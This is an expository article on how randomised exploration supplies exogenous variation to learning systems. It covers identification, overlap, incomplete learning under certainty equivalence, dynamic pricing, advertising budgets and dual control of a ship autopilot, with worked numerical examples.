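# Randomised exploration as a source of exogenous variation in systems that learn from their own decisions

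## Why a system that learns from its own decisions needs outside variation

Randomised exploration is the deliberate use of chance in choosing actions by a system that learns from the results of its actions. The system may be a phone app that sends health messages, a firm that sets prices, a central bank that sets an interest rate or a program that places advertisements. Its records contain only the results of what it did, and what it did depended on what it already believed. A mistaken belief can therefore prevent the system from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Randomly chosen actions do not depend on those beliefs, so comparing their results can show how outcomes respond to the system's actions.

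In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the system observes a state S at each decision time, takes an action A, receives a numerical outcome R and updates what it has learned before observing the next state. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. One of their examples is HeartSteps, a phone programme that encourages physical activity. Its action is to send a walking suggestion or send nothing, and its state can include where the user is and whether the user is already moving.

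The search engine Bing estimates the probability that a user will click on each advertisement and uses those estimates to help decide which advertisements appear. Bottou, Peters and colleagues pointed out in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) that the placements therefore also change the data on which engineers will train later models. Designers who think of their system as a predictor can easily forget this effect.

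Variation in an action is exogenous when it is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, as when a coin toss decides the action. An action is endogenous when it is related to unobserved causes of the outcome, as when a doctor gives the stronger drug to patients who look worse in ways the chart does not record. Some economists use "endogenous" more broadly. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses the term for any data that depend on the agent's own actions. This definition covers every system that learns from its own decisions, even if its actions have no hidden cause.

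A parameter is identified when unlimited data would fit only one value of it. Suppose a firm has only ever charged $10 and sells about 50 units a day. Demand might be 100 − 5p or 70 − 2p, where p is the price. Both lines give 50 units at $10, so another million days at that price would not show which is right. If the firm believes demand is 100 − 5p and has no costs, $10 maximises its revenue, so it has no reason to change the price. If demand is actually 70 − 2p, it should charge $17.50 and take in $612.50 a day instead of $500. Rawat (2026) stresses in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that neither more data nor a better estimator fixes a failure of identification. Consistency, the convergence of an estimate to the true value as data accumulate, depends on identification because no estimator can converge to the truth under both demand lines when both produce the same data.

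### An app that reminds people to walk

Suppose an app sends a reminder only on days when its user has been inactive by noon. On inactive days the user walks 2,000 steps without a reminder and 2,500 with one. On active days the user walks 8,000. The app's records fill only half of the table below.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive day | 2,000 (true, but never observed) | 2,500 |
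| Active day | 8,000 | never observed |

The raw comparison sets reminded days, at 2,500 steps, against days without a reminder, at 8,000. It suggests that a reminder costs 5,500 steps. In truth a reminder adds 500 on the days when the app sends one. A system that took the raw figure at face value would stop sending reminders and lose those 500 steps every inactive day. (Stopping would at last fill the empty cell for inactive days, though only by setting one month against another, with the weather and everything else free to change in between.)

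The usual remedy is to compare like with like, here by looking at inactive days alone. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, sets out what that remedy needs. Within each state, the days with and without the action must be alike, on average, in everything else that matters; epidemiologists call this conditional exchangeability. Each state must also contain both kinds of day. The second requirement is overlap, or positivity, and for a yes-or-no action it reads

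0 < P(A = 1 | S = s) < 1 for every relevant state s.

The probability in the middle is the propensity, the chance that the rule takes the action in that state. The app always sends a reminder on inactive days (propensity 1) and never on active days (propensity 0), so overlap fails in both states. Adjusting for the state can't help, because neither state has days both with and without a reminder to compare.

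Statistical software does not always warn users when the data lack a needed comparison. In Labrecque's invented example, some tertiary hospitals adopt a prenatal programme, but no non-tertiary hospitals (those without specialist referral services) do. A regression that adjusts for hospital type estimates an effect of zero. This estimate comes entirely from the tertiary hospitals, but a reader could easily mistake it for the effect at all hospitals. The problem is more severe in the app's data because the "reminder" and "inactive" columns are identical. A regression can separate their effects only with an assumption about one of the empty cells, and the answer then comes from that assumption.

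Suppose the app now withholds the reminder at random on 10% of inactive days. Out of 100 inactive days, about 10 pass without a reminder and average 2,000 steps, while the other 90 average 2,500. The difference of 500 steps is the true gain from the reminder.

Even with randomisation, the analyst has to account for the state. If 100 active days are added to the same data and everything is pooled, the days without a reminder average about 7,455 steps, so reminders still appear to reduce the count by nearly 5,000. The analyst has to compare days within the same state or weight each day by one over the probability of the action it received (its propensity). Under that weighting, each inactive day without a reminder counts as ten inactive days, and each one with a reminder counts as 1.11. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the general version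 for sequences of decisions. Because the weights depend on the propensities, a system that randomises should log them along with its actions.

Each withheld reminder forgoes 500 steps, so the 10% coin loses an average of 50 steps per inactive day. Regret is the total of such losses, measured against always following the best policy. Suppose daily steps on inactive days have a standard deviation of 1,500. After 400 inactive days, 40 of them without a reminder, the estimated gain from a reminder has a standard error of 250, so a true gain of 500 is two standard errors from zero. A fair coin would reach that precision in 144 inactive days, but it would lose more steps because it would withhold 72 reminders instead of 40.

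Neither coin provides data for the other empty cell, reminders on active days. The app can't estimate their effect until it sometimes sends them.

### Three obstacles that randomness can remove

The problem in the reminder example is a state with only one action. Two other problems can affect the same data, and people often call all three "bias" without distinguishing them.

One obstacle is that the action varies too little. This can happen even without states or hidden causes, as with the firm stuck at $10. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner who chooses x and observes y = α + βx + ε, where ε is random noise. The learner picks x before the noise arrives, so x is independent of it and is not endogenous in the econometrician's sense. But x varies only through the learner's own choices, which may not move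 it enough to reveal β. In their model, each new action increases the precision of the slope estimate by roughly the square of its distance from the average past action. An advertiser who moves the budget by 1 from its past average therefore learns about a hundredth as much about the slope as one who moves it by 10. A learner whose beliefs are settling makes small moves, and Kaji and colleagues prove that under mild conditions such a learner almost never reaches the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) extends the finding to learners who value information. A random disturbance solves this problem by moving x whether or not beliefs have settled, provided the disturbance does not shrink too fast.

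States with only one action violate overlap, and the remedy depends on the cause. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) separates deterministic violations, where something rules the action out, from stochastic ones, where the data happen to contain few or no cases of it. The app's original rule caused a deterministic violation, which the coin removed. A stochastic one can remain, because a user with eight inactive days in a month has a 43% chance of never having a reminder withheld. Collecting more days of data fixes that, but it doesn't help where the action is illegal or medically unsafe in some state. Nobody may randomise the action there, so the response to it stays unknown unless a model fills it in.

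Hidden causes are harder to spot, because the data can look rich. Bottou and colleagues give a well-known example in which the cause was recorded. Among 700 patients with kidney stones, a less invasive procedure succeeded for 83% of the 350 who had it, and open surgery succeeded for 78% of the other 350. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Splitting the patients by stone size corrects the error, since the records include stone size and both treatments were used for both sizes. If stone size had not been recorded, the same data would have favoured the wrong treatment.

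"Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems" (Bottou et al., 2013) gives an example from Bing's advertising data. The second advertisement on a page drew clicks 7.5% of the time when the model rated the top advertisement highly and 6.2% when it did not. But when the pages were split by the second advertisement's own rating, it drew fewer clicks in both groups when the top advertisement was rated highly. The paper suggests that the most likely explanation is the user's intention, since people who are ready to buy click more on everything. The log contained the model's ratings, which partly reflect intention, but not intention itself, and the paper warns that other unknown causes might reverse the conclusion again.

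A random draw removes this obstacle too, because it is independent of both hidden and recorded causes. An automated rule can also avoid this obstacle without any randomness. Bareinboim and colleagues show that no hidden cause can link a system's actions to the outcomes when the system acts only on recorded inputs, plus noise independent of everything else. The reminder app met this condition from the start, and its only problem was a lack of overlap. However, Rawat warns that exploration improves the coverage of actions without removing hidden causes, which seems to contradict the claim that a random draw removes this obstacle.

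Randomisation prevents bias only in the part of the action that the random draw decides. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an app sends a reminder to walk, and the user switches notifications off when ill. The user also walks less when ill, so comparing days when the user saw a reminder with days when they did not makes the reminder look more effective than it is, because the ill days fall in the second group. Comparing days by what the coin prescribed avoids this bias, because illness is equally common in both groups. That comparison measures the effect of the app's decision to send a reminder, which is smaller than the effect of a reminder the user sees.

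Some problems fall outside all three. In Labrecque's hospital example, the programme lowers neonatal deaths by 0.3 per 1,000 births, but mislabelling 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group shrinks the apparent difference to 0.18. An app that logs reminders the phone never displayed also misrecords treatment, even if it assigns them at random. One unit's treatment can also affect other units. Several advertisers compete in every Bing auction, and Bottou and colleagues doubted that anyone could randomise users and advertisers at the same time.

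### What an experiment is for, and where the idea came from

People run experiments to choose among fixed alternatives or to write a rule that picks an action in each state, and they do not always keep these purposes apart. A company that wants to know whether a new version of its website beats the old one splits its users at random, waits and compares the averages. For an advertising system, Bottou and colleagues put the wait at a couple of months, with every variant fully built before it is tested. The result ranks the alternatives that ran, which is enough to choose among them. Writing a rule requires an estimate of how the outcome responds to the action in each state, good enough to predict how an untried rule would perform. A trial of "always remind" against "never remind" would rank those two policies, but its averages alone could miss that the best rule reminds on some days and not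 on others. The same trial can serve both purposes if it records the state and has enough days in each. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) discusses how economists have also tried to estimate responses by combining trials with explicit models of behaviour.

Experimenters used chance before anyone had a general theory of why they should. *The origin of randomization* describes how the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow used shuffled cards to decide whether the second of two weights would be heavier or lighter than the first, so that their subjects could not guess. Ronald Fisher, a statistician who joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in England in 1919, made the systematic case for randomisation. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he advised experimenters to arrange their plots "deliberately at random". Bareinboim and colleagues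 trace this advice to a worry that farmers put pesticide on their best land. Fisher's later note on the paper instead gives his aims as greater precision and a valid estimate of error, though a random layout also addresses the worry about good land. Speed (1990) writes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher could not then have cited a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on these principles. By 1935, when Fisher's book on the design of experiments appeared, many national agricultural services were using them.

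A trial in this tradition keeps its probabilities fixed until the end, and nobody acts on the result before then. In 1933, William R. Thompson proposed acting on the evidence as it came in, by giving each treatment with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that it is the best one. In the reminder app, an estimated gain of 500 steps with a standard error of 250 leaves a probability of about 2.3% that withholding is better (assuming normal errors and no initial leaning either way). Thompson's scheme would then withhold the reminder on about one inactive day in 44, where the original coin withheld it on one in ten. The draw is still random, but its odds now depend on the system's estimates, and informative days become rarer as those estimates become more certain.

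## How a correct model can still settle on a wrong answer

Unlike Thompson's scheme, many systems never randomise. They estimate how outcomes respond to actions, then take the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Economists and control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Such a system can get stuck like the firm that only ever charged $10, even if its model has the correct form and it updates without error. Incomplete learning occurs when a system's own actions stop producing informative data while its estimate is still wrong.

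Kaji and colleagues use the model y = α + βx + ε. Suppose x is an advertiser's budget and y is its sales. Here α is the baseline, β is the return to advertising, and ε is noise with mean zero and standard deviation one. A budget of x costs x²/2, so the best budget is β. The advertiser doesn't know α or β, so it uses estimates a and b and sets x = b.

Suppose that α and β are both 1, but the advertiser believes they are 1.25 and 0.5. It spends 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. True average sales at that budget are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Average sales match its forecast, so the advertiser has no reason to revise its beliefs. It earns 1.375 a period after costs, whereas a budget of 1 would earn 1.5.

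A pair like (1.25, 0.5) is a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief, a concept that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced. This means that the action is best given the belief, and the belief correctly predicts the average outcome of that action. The belief can still be badly wrong about every other action. In this example, every pair with a = 1 + b − b² qualifies, so the wrong equilibria form a curve. An advertiser with the belief (1, 0), for instance, thinks advertising does nothing, spends nothing, and sees the baseline sales it expected.

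If a random draw moves the budget to 1.5, true sales average 2.5, while the belief (1.25, 0.5) predicts 2.0. Noise can hide this gap of 0.5 in a single period, but after 16 periods at that budget, average sales have a standard error of 0.25, so the gap is two standard errors.

That these beliefs exist does not show that anyone ends up holding one. The advertiser above had no doubts, but a learner with doubts revises its estimates every period, and its budget changes slightly each time. Two different budgets, each observed often enough, would determine a line. The difficulty is whether these small changes give the budget enough variation to do the same.

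### Sellers who stop learning

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a shop choosing among a finite set of prices would eventually find the best one. The shop had a prior belief about demand and chose prices to maximise expected discounted revenue over an unlimited future, so it took the value of information into account. As Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao (2012) summarise the result in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty*, such a shop still tries the other prices only a finite number of times and then stays with one, which is not necessarily the best. A run of bad luck can make a good price look poor, and if the shop then expects further trials of that price to cost more than they would bring in, it never goes back to it.

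A seller can fail to learn the true demand even when it can choose from a continuum of prices instead of a finite list. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied such a seller when one of two straight demand lines is the true one. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, McLennan proved that for some pairs of lines, even a discounting seller who prices optimally has a positive probability of never learning which line is true. This is because its prices can converge to the point where the lines cross, and a sale at that price is equally likely under both. In 1989 Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko studied optimal experimentation with an unknown linear process, which is the advertiser's situation.

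Harrison and colleagues (2012) kept the two demand curves but studied a myopic seller, one who charges the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. In their linear example, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give 50% at a price of 1. A seller who puts probability 2/3 on the flatter line finds that 1 is the best price, charges it, and learns nothing from any sale or refusal. Other starting beliefs do change, but Harrison and colleagues prove that a belief can never cross 2/3 when both curves are straight lines. Their formula implies that if the seller starts at even odds, its belief always converges to 2/3 when the flatter line is true, and does so half the time when the steeper line is true. If the flatter line is true, the seller ends up charging about 1 and collecting an average of 0.50 per customer, when a price of 1.33 would bring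 in 0.53.

The paper offers two repairs. The seller can keep its price at least a fixed distance from the crossing point, or it can charge a fixed test price whenever its belief comes close to 2/3. Either repair keeps total losses below a constant, however many customers arrive. In simulations, a seller using neither repair had lost the ideal revenue from about 27 customers after the first 500, and the loss was still rising steadily. A well-chosen test price held the loss to about four customers' worth after 2,000, while a test price of 1, where the curves cross, lost about 144 with the same trigger for testing.

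Neither repair uses randomness. These models have no hidden causes, so any move to an informative price is enough. Drawing prices at random is a convenient way to guarantee such moves, because the seller doesn't need to know in advance where the crossing point lies.

A seller choosing between two complete demand curves needs only one more piece of information. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) studies a harder problem, in which the demand curve is linear but both its intercept and slope are unknown. The paper proves that in the worst case every pricing policy loses revenue of at least order √T over T periods, compared with a seller who knows the curve. A seller who simply re-estimates the line and charges the price that looks best can get stuck at a wrong price, and the lost revenue then grows in proportion to T.

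The minimum loss falls to order log T if the seller already knows the expected demand at one price, perhaps because it has charged that price for years. Sales at any other price then help the seller estimate the demand line, so it can keep learning while it charges the best price.

Keskin and Zeevi also give conditions under which a policy does about as well as possible when both parameters are unknown. After t periods, the squared distances of past prices from their average must add up to at least a constant multiple of √t, and the squared departures from the price that looked best at the time must add up to no more than a constant multiple of √t. A seller can meet both conditions by charging two fixed test prices about √t times each. Or it can keep each new price a minimum distance from the historical average and let that distance shrink like t^(−1/4). Over T periods, these policies lose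 at most a constant multiple of √T log T.

The simplest case in which learning stops is a line through the origin, y = θx + ε, with only θ unknown. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) gives an example in which the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the rule sets x to the current estimate minus 1. If the estimate ever reaches 1, the rule sets x to zero, the outcome is pure noise, and the estimate stays at 1. When the estimate is close to 1, x is small and the learner learns slowly. In 2,000 simulated runs, 20% of the estimates had converged to 1 after 10,000 periods, and those same runs were still at 1 after 30,000. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability for every steadily increasing or decreasing rule of this kind, whenever the true θ differs from the value at which the estimate gets stuck.

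### Why small moves lead to smaller ones

In the advertiser's problem, failure goes from one run in five to nearly certain when the intercept is also unknown. Any action then becomes uninformative once the learner keeps repeating it, whereas x = 0 was the only uninformative action when there was one unknown parameter.

Kaji and colleagues start with a learner who holds a normal (bell-shaped) belief about α and β and updates it exactly by Bayes' rule. Write x̄ for the average past action and D for the gap between the next action and x̄. Let A be the number of observations, with the prior belief counted as if it came from some data of its own. Let V be the slope precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the learner's belief about β. The exact formula for how the squared gap adds to precision is

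V(t+1) = V(t) + [A(t) / (A(t) + 1)] × D(t)².

The estimate of the slope moves in proportion to the same gap:

b(t+1) − b(t) = [A(t) D(t) / ((A(t) + 1) V(t+1))] × (outcome − prediction).

When D is zero, the learner puts the whole surprise down to the intercept.

These two equations make the gap feed on itself. Take the advertiser's rule, x = b, and suppose that it has many observations and is close to the truth. The fraction A/(A + 1) is then close to one, and its prediction errors are almost entirely noise. The estimate b therefore changes by about (D/V)ε, and so does the budget. The average past budget hardly moves. That leaves a new gap of

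D(t+1) ≈ (1 + ε(t+1) / V(t)) × D(t).

Each period therefore multiplies the gap by a random factor with an average of one. Repeated multiplication tends to shrink the gap because the expected logarithm of the factor is negative. For example, a gap that grows by half in one period and falls by half in the next ends up at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size. A smaller gap then moves the slope estimate less, which moves the next action less.

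But as V grows, the random factor gets closer to one and the gap shrinks more slowly. If the gap shrank slowly enough, precision could grow without limit and the learner would reach the truth. Kaji and colleagues prove that this outcome has probability zero under two conditions on the rule. In nearly every case, the squared gaps add up to a finite total.

One condition is that the rule be smooth near certainty, so that a small change in belief produces a small change in action. The other is transversality. Let h(a, b) be the action that the rule would take if the learner were certain of a and b, and let h with a subscript denote its rate of change in that variable. Transversality requires

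h_b ≠ h × h_a.

The earlier belief (1.25, 0.5) and the belief (1.20, 0.6) both predict sales of 1.5 at a budget of 0.5, so no amount of data at that budget can distinguish them. Yet under the rule x = b, moving from the first belief to the second raises the budget from 0.5 to 0.6. Transversality holds when the action responds to such undetectable changes in belief. (For x = b, h_b is 1 and h_a is 0, so the two sides are 1 and 0.) This responsiveness prevents learning because it ties each movement of the action to the noise in the slope estimate, which produces the shrinking gap. The result is surprising because a rule that reacts to beliefs seems to keep experimenting.

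For almost every true pair (α, β) at which both conditions hold, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. The action also converges, and the learner correctly predicts the average outcome at that action. The theorem applies whether or not the rule comes from optimisation, so it covers both a firm that spends a base amount plus a multiple of the estimated return and an AI agent instructed to maximise each period's payoff. A spending cap produces the same failure more directly. A firm that thinks advertising is worth more spending than the cap allows will spend at the cap every period and observe outcomes only at that level.

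"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, and the theorem does not give the size of the error, which depends on the precision at which learning stops. If the initial belief fairly described the learner's uncertainty, the typical error is about 0.5 at a final precision of 4 and about 0.1 at a final precision of 100. The learner does not become falsely certain, because its belief about the slope keeps a positive variance forever. A learner who understands its own rule knows from the start that it will end up with the wrong slope.

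Kaji and colleagues also prove a theorem about a learner who starts near a particular wrong belief. In the advertising example, the advertiser begins close to (1.25, 0.5), fairly sure of the slope and almost certain of average sales at its current budget. The probability that it stays near that belief approaches one as its starting belief gets closer to the equilibrium. This strengthens a 2018 result by Paul Heidhues and co-authors about an overconfident person who learns the wrong lesson about the world because he never doubts his inflated view of his own ability. The advertiser is willing to revise both estimates, yet it can still keep crediting its baseline with sales that the advertising brought in.

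Luck alone can also produce this kind of overconfidence. In the paper's simulation, 2,000 advertisers had the same model and starting belief, and differed only in the noise they saw. α and β were both 10, and the advertisers' initial estimates were exactly right, though the standard deviation of their belief about the slope was about 3. After 5,000 periods, their estimates were spread along the curve of equilibrium beliefs and had almost stopped changing. In 56% of the runs, the advertiser overestimated its baseline and underestimated the effect of advertising, and in the other 44% it did the reverse.

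### Looking ahead does not restore learning

The advertiser so far has cared only about the current period. One who plans ahead has a reason to try an unusual budget, because what it learns will improve later decisions. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* examines learners who weigh that benefit correctly. They discount the future by a factor δ, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today. The theorem is nearly as bleak as before. For every δ below one, every optimal policy ends with a wrong slope with probability one at almost every regular parameter. (A parameter is regular if the best action is unique and meets a few technical conditions. In the advertising, pricing and inflation examples, the parameters that fail these conditions have zero prior probability.)

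The earlier proof does not simply carry over, because an optimal policy need not be smooth. The later proof instead shows that, near a firm belief, the policy differs from a smooth rule only by an amount of the order of the square of the remaining uncertainty and the current gap. The paper's explanation is that, near a firm belief, the loss from a small experiment and the value of what the learner finds out are both proportional to the square of the experiment's size.

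A rough calculation shows why the advertiser stops experimenting. Suppose its budget equals both the estimated slope and the past average, and it considers a single deviation of size d.

- The deviation costs d²/2 in the current period.
- It adds about d² to the slope precision, which lowers the variance of the slope belief, w, by about w²d².
- Lower variance makes later budgets more accurate, and this gains about w²d²/2 in each later period, or w²d²/2 × δ/(1 − δ) in total after discounting.

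The d² cancels, so the size of the experiment doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. It is worthwhile only while w² × δ/(1 − δ) exceeds one. At δ = 0.6, the variance w has to be above 0.82, a standard deviation of about 0.9. The standard deviation has to be above about 0.32 at δ = 0.99, and above 0.1 at δ = 0.9999. A more patient advertiser still stops experimenting eventually, but it gets closer to the truth first. This calculation ignores the possibility of later experiments, which the full theorem takes into account.

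The paper's simulations use a discount factor δ of 0.6 and follow 256 runs for 1,000 periods in each case. In the advertising example, α and β are both 1. One group of runs starts with an estimated slope of 0.5 and ends with a median of 0.53, while another starts at 1.5 and ends with a median of 1.36. Both groups start with a slope variance of 0.25, which by the rough calculation is too low for a deliberate experiment to be worthwhile unless δ is at least about 0.94. A third group starts from a wrong equilibrium with a negative slope and more uncertainty, and some of its runs freeze while others keep learning. In the pricing example, where the true slope is −1, the median estimates end at −1.57 and −0.66, depending on the starting belief.

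With a discount factor of 0.6, a firm values a payoff ten periods away at about 0.6% of its face value. Few firms are that impatient if a period is a day, so the simulations illustrate the theorem well but are weak evidence of how far off a patient firm would end up.

### The price of learning everything

Independent random deviations stop the precision from levelling off. Suppose the advertiser adds a random amount η to the budget its rule selects each period. Let η have mean zero and variance σ², and let it be independent of everything else. The gap is now the rule's own gap plus η. Because η is independent of the past and averages zero, the expected squared gap is

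(rule's budget − average past budget)² + σ².

This is at least σ², however closely the rule's budget follows the average. Expected precision therefore grows by about σ² or more each period, reaching at least about V(0) + σ²T after T periods. By the law of large numbers, actual precision grows at the same rate, as long as limits on the budget don't cut off the deviations. Kaji and colleagues prove that, apart from cases of probability zero, the learner reaches the truth if and only if precision grows without bound. So the advertiser learns both α and β.

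The random deviations also cost the advertiser σ²/2 a period. With σ = 0.1, that is only 0.005, but the advertiser needs about 10,000 periods to reach a precision of 100. With σ = 0.5, it needs about 400 periods, but the deviations cost 0.125 a period, as much as the wrong belief (1.25, 0.5) did. An advertiser who kept up deviations of that size forever would know the return to advertising but earn no more than before.

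The obvious answer is to let the deviations shrink. If their variance in period t is 1/√t, they add about 2√T to the precision over T periods and cost about √T in total. After 10,000 periods the precision has risen by 200 and the average cost has been 0.01 a period, and the average keeps falling toward zero. This agrees with the √T of the pricing problem. (Control engineers have worked out in more detail how quickly such noise should shrink.)

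An infinitely patient learner, who judges a policy only by its long-run average payoff, loses nothing from shrinking deviations. *Part II* proves that a policy achieves the best possible average exactly when its total regret grows more slowly than T, so a policy can learn fully and still be optimal. But for any discount factor below one, a policy with a positive probability of learning a regular parameter completely cannot be optimal. It keeps experimenting after an impatient learner would stop, and the benefits come too late to make up for the payoff lost.

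Different assumptions about patience may help explain why economists and computer scientists disagree about whether a learner should find the truth. Much of the work on bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, judges a method by whether its average regret goes to zero. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* points out that this standard corresponds to infinite patience. A method can meet it even if every decision maker who discounts future payoffs would reject that method.

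The discounted payoff counts only what the slope is worth to this decision maker in this one repeated decision. If the advertiser plans to enter another market, or a different team will use its records to write a rule for new situations, stopping early loses information whose value the calculation omits. A designer who wants to learn the response itself can't rely on an impatient system to keep estimating it. Someone has to add the missing value to the objective or require the system to keep deviating from the action it currently estimates to be best.

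### Rules and settings that escape the result

Some rules can learn without any added variation. Suppose a rule sets the action so that the predicted outcome equals a target, a + bx = y*. If a and b change in a way that leaves the prediction at the current action alone, the prediction is still on target and the action stays put. Transversality therefore fails everywhere. Kaji and colleagues take a case with a target of zero and a true pair of (0, 1), and find that a learner who starts with a belief concentrated near the truth learns it completely with probability close to one. The wrong belief (0, 2) predicts the right outcome at the action it recommends, yet the probability that the learner stays near it with finite precision is zero. The gaps still shrink, but too slowly for their squares to have a finite sum. (Gaps that shrink like 1/√t behave this way. Gaps that shrink like 1/t do not.)

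Repeated least-squares estimation can also fail to find the right parameters when the aim is to hold an outcome at a target. In 1976 T. W. Anderson and John Taylor conjectured from simulations that it would find them in problems of this type, such as choosing a drug dose. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982 with an example in which the action could converge to the edge of its permitted range and stay there. A limit on the dose can therefore stop learning even if the rule would otherwise have kept changing the dose.

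Jumps can also help. In a second example by Harrison and colleagues, with two S-shaped demand curves, the myopic price jumps over the crossing point as the seller's belief changes, so the seller never gets stuck there. Greedy choices are enough for learning in other settings too. But a rule that moves in discrete steps can also do worse than a smooth one. *Part II* notes that with a finite set of actions, or a fixed cost for each change, the optimal action eventually stops changing.

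Kaji and colleagues prove their theorems only for a linear response with normal noise, fixed parameters and no other players who react. They add that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or naturally occurring variation could change the conclusion. Linearity may matter less than it seems, because Keskin and Zeevi extend their own result on stuck estimates to a family of nonlinear responses, though again with one unknown parameter.

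A changing parameter does not always correct a wrong estimate. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with a true θ that moved back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, and 20% of the runs still converged to 1, because an action of zero gives no information about θ whatever its current value. The learner does escape if θ drifts away from the stuck estimate faster than a critical rate. They also found that the learner can escape without drift or deliberate experiments if it limits how much past data the estimate uses and adjusts that window as learning proceeds. An estimate based on few observations stays noisy, and the noise keeps changing the action. With suitable windows, the method becomes accurate when θ is constant and can follow θ when it changes slowly.

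## Adding noise to a feedback controller

The advertiser stopped learning because its budget stopped changing. A controller that reacts to a changing state can keep varying its action indefinitely and still never learn the action's effect.

Consider an autopilot that keeps a ship on its heading. Let x be the heading error in degrees, u the rudder command, and w the random push of the waves, with a standard deviation of one. The next error is

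x' = ax + bu + w.

Here a is the share of the error that carries over if the autopilot does nothing, and b is the effect of the rudder. The autopilot uses the feedback rule u = −kx, where the gain k sets how strongly it corrects. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

x' = (a − bk)x + w.

The autopilot's records therefore depend on a and b only through a − bk. Suppose k = 0.7. A ship with a = 1.2 and b = 1 is unstable and drifts 20% further off course each step if left alone. A ship with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 straightens by itself and responds half as strongly to the rudder as the first. The two ships produce the same records no matter how long the voyage lasts, because 1.2 − 0.7 and 0.85 − 0.35 both equal 0.5.

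The two ships need different autopilots, though. Suppose the aim is to minimise the long-run average of x² + u², which penalises both heading errors and rudder use. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, because the system is linear and the penalty is quadratic. The best gain is about 0.79 for the unstable ship and 0.56 for the steady one.

Certainty equivalence can get stuck here too. Suppose the ship is the unstable one, but the autopilot's estimate is a = 0.993 and b = 0.705. The best gain for that estimate is 0.7. With that gain, the predicted and true coefficients are both 0.5, so the autopilot keeps the gain and performs about 1.8% worse than it would with the best gain for the actual ship.

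Least squares fails for the same reason. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for its error, which requires inverting a matrix built from the sums of x², xu and u². That matrix has no inverse when u is always −0.7x. Overlap also fails, because each heading error always gets the same rudder command. An analyst can often use a linear model to fill such gaps with data from other states, but not here, because the command is itself a linear function of the state. Regressing x' on u alone is worse. The slope is −0.5/0.7, or about −0.71, so the rudder appears to push the ship the wrong way.

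### Separating the rudder from the ship

Now let the autopilot add a random amount η to each command, with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the waves and of everything that has happened so far. The rule becomes u = −kx + η, and the next error is

x' = (a − bk)x + bη + w.

Because η is unrelated to x and w, the average of x' × η is bσ², and dividing by σ² gives b. The relation between x' and x still gives a − bk, so adding bk gives a.

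After T steps, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 1/(σ√T). To tell b = 1 from b = 0.5 by two standard errors, the autopilot needs about 64 steps with σ = 0.5, or 1,600 steps with σ = 0.1. The waves already move x, so the autopilot can estimate a − bk with almost no added noise. After the 1,600 steps, the standard error is about 0.02 for a − bk and 0.25 for b. The errors in the estimates of a and b are therefore correlated. If the estimate of b is too high by 0.25, the estimate of a will be too high by about 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175.

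Other changes to the rule can also separate a from b. If the autopilot changes its gain from 0.7 to 0.3, the unstable ship's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the steady ship's rises only to 0.7. The gain can stay fixed if the autopilot responds to the previous heading error instead of the current one. Its records then give a and bk as separate coefficients, and dividing bk by the known k gives b. All these methods move the rudder in a way that the current heading error does not fully determine. Independent noise does this without relying on a delay or a second gain that happens to be informative.

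### Probing, caution and persistent excitation

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control in 1960. As *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes it, Feldbaum's controller has to combine probing, which improves its knowledge of the system, with caution, which keeps the system stable. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts this with ordinary adaptive control, which uses only past observations. A dual controller also accounts for what its next action will let it observe.

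In principle, the ideal mixture of probing and caution can be found by dynamic programming, which works backwards from future decisions to the present one. The state must then include the controller's uncertainty. For the ship, if beliefs about a and b are normally distributed, the controller must plan over the heading error, the estimates of a and b, their two variances and their covariance. This increases the number of state variables from one to six, and larger systems quickly become impractical. Engineers therefore use approximations, many of which are also called "dual control". Adding random noise is a particularly crude form of probing, because the size of the noise need not depend on which parameters are uncertain.

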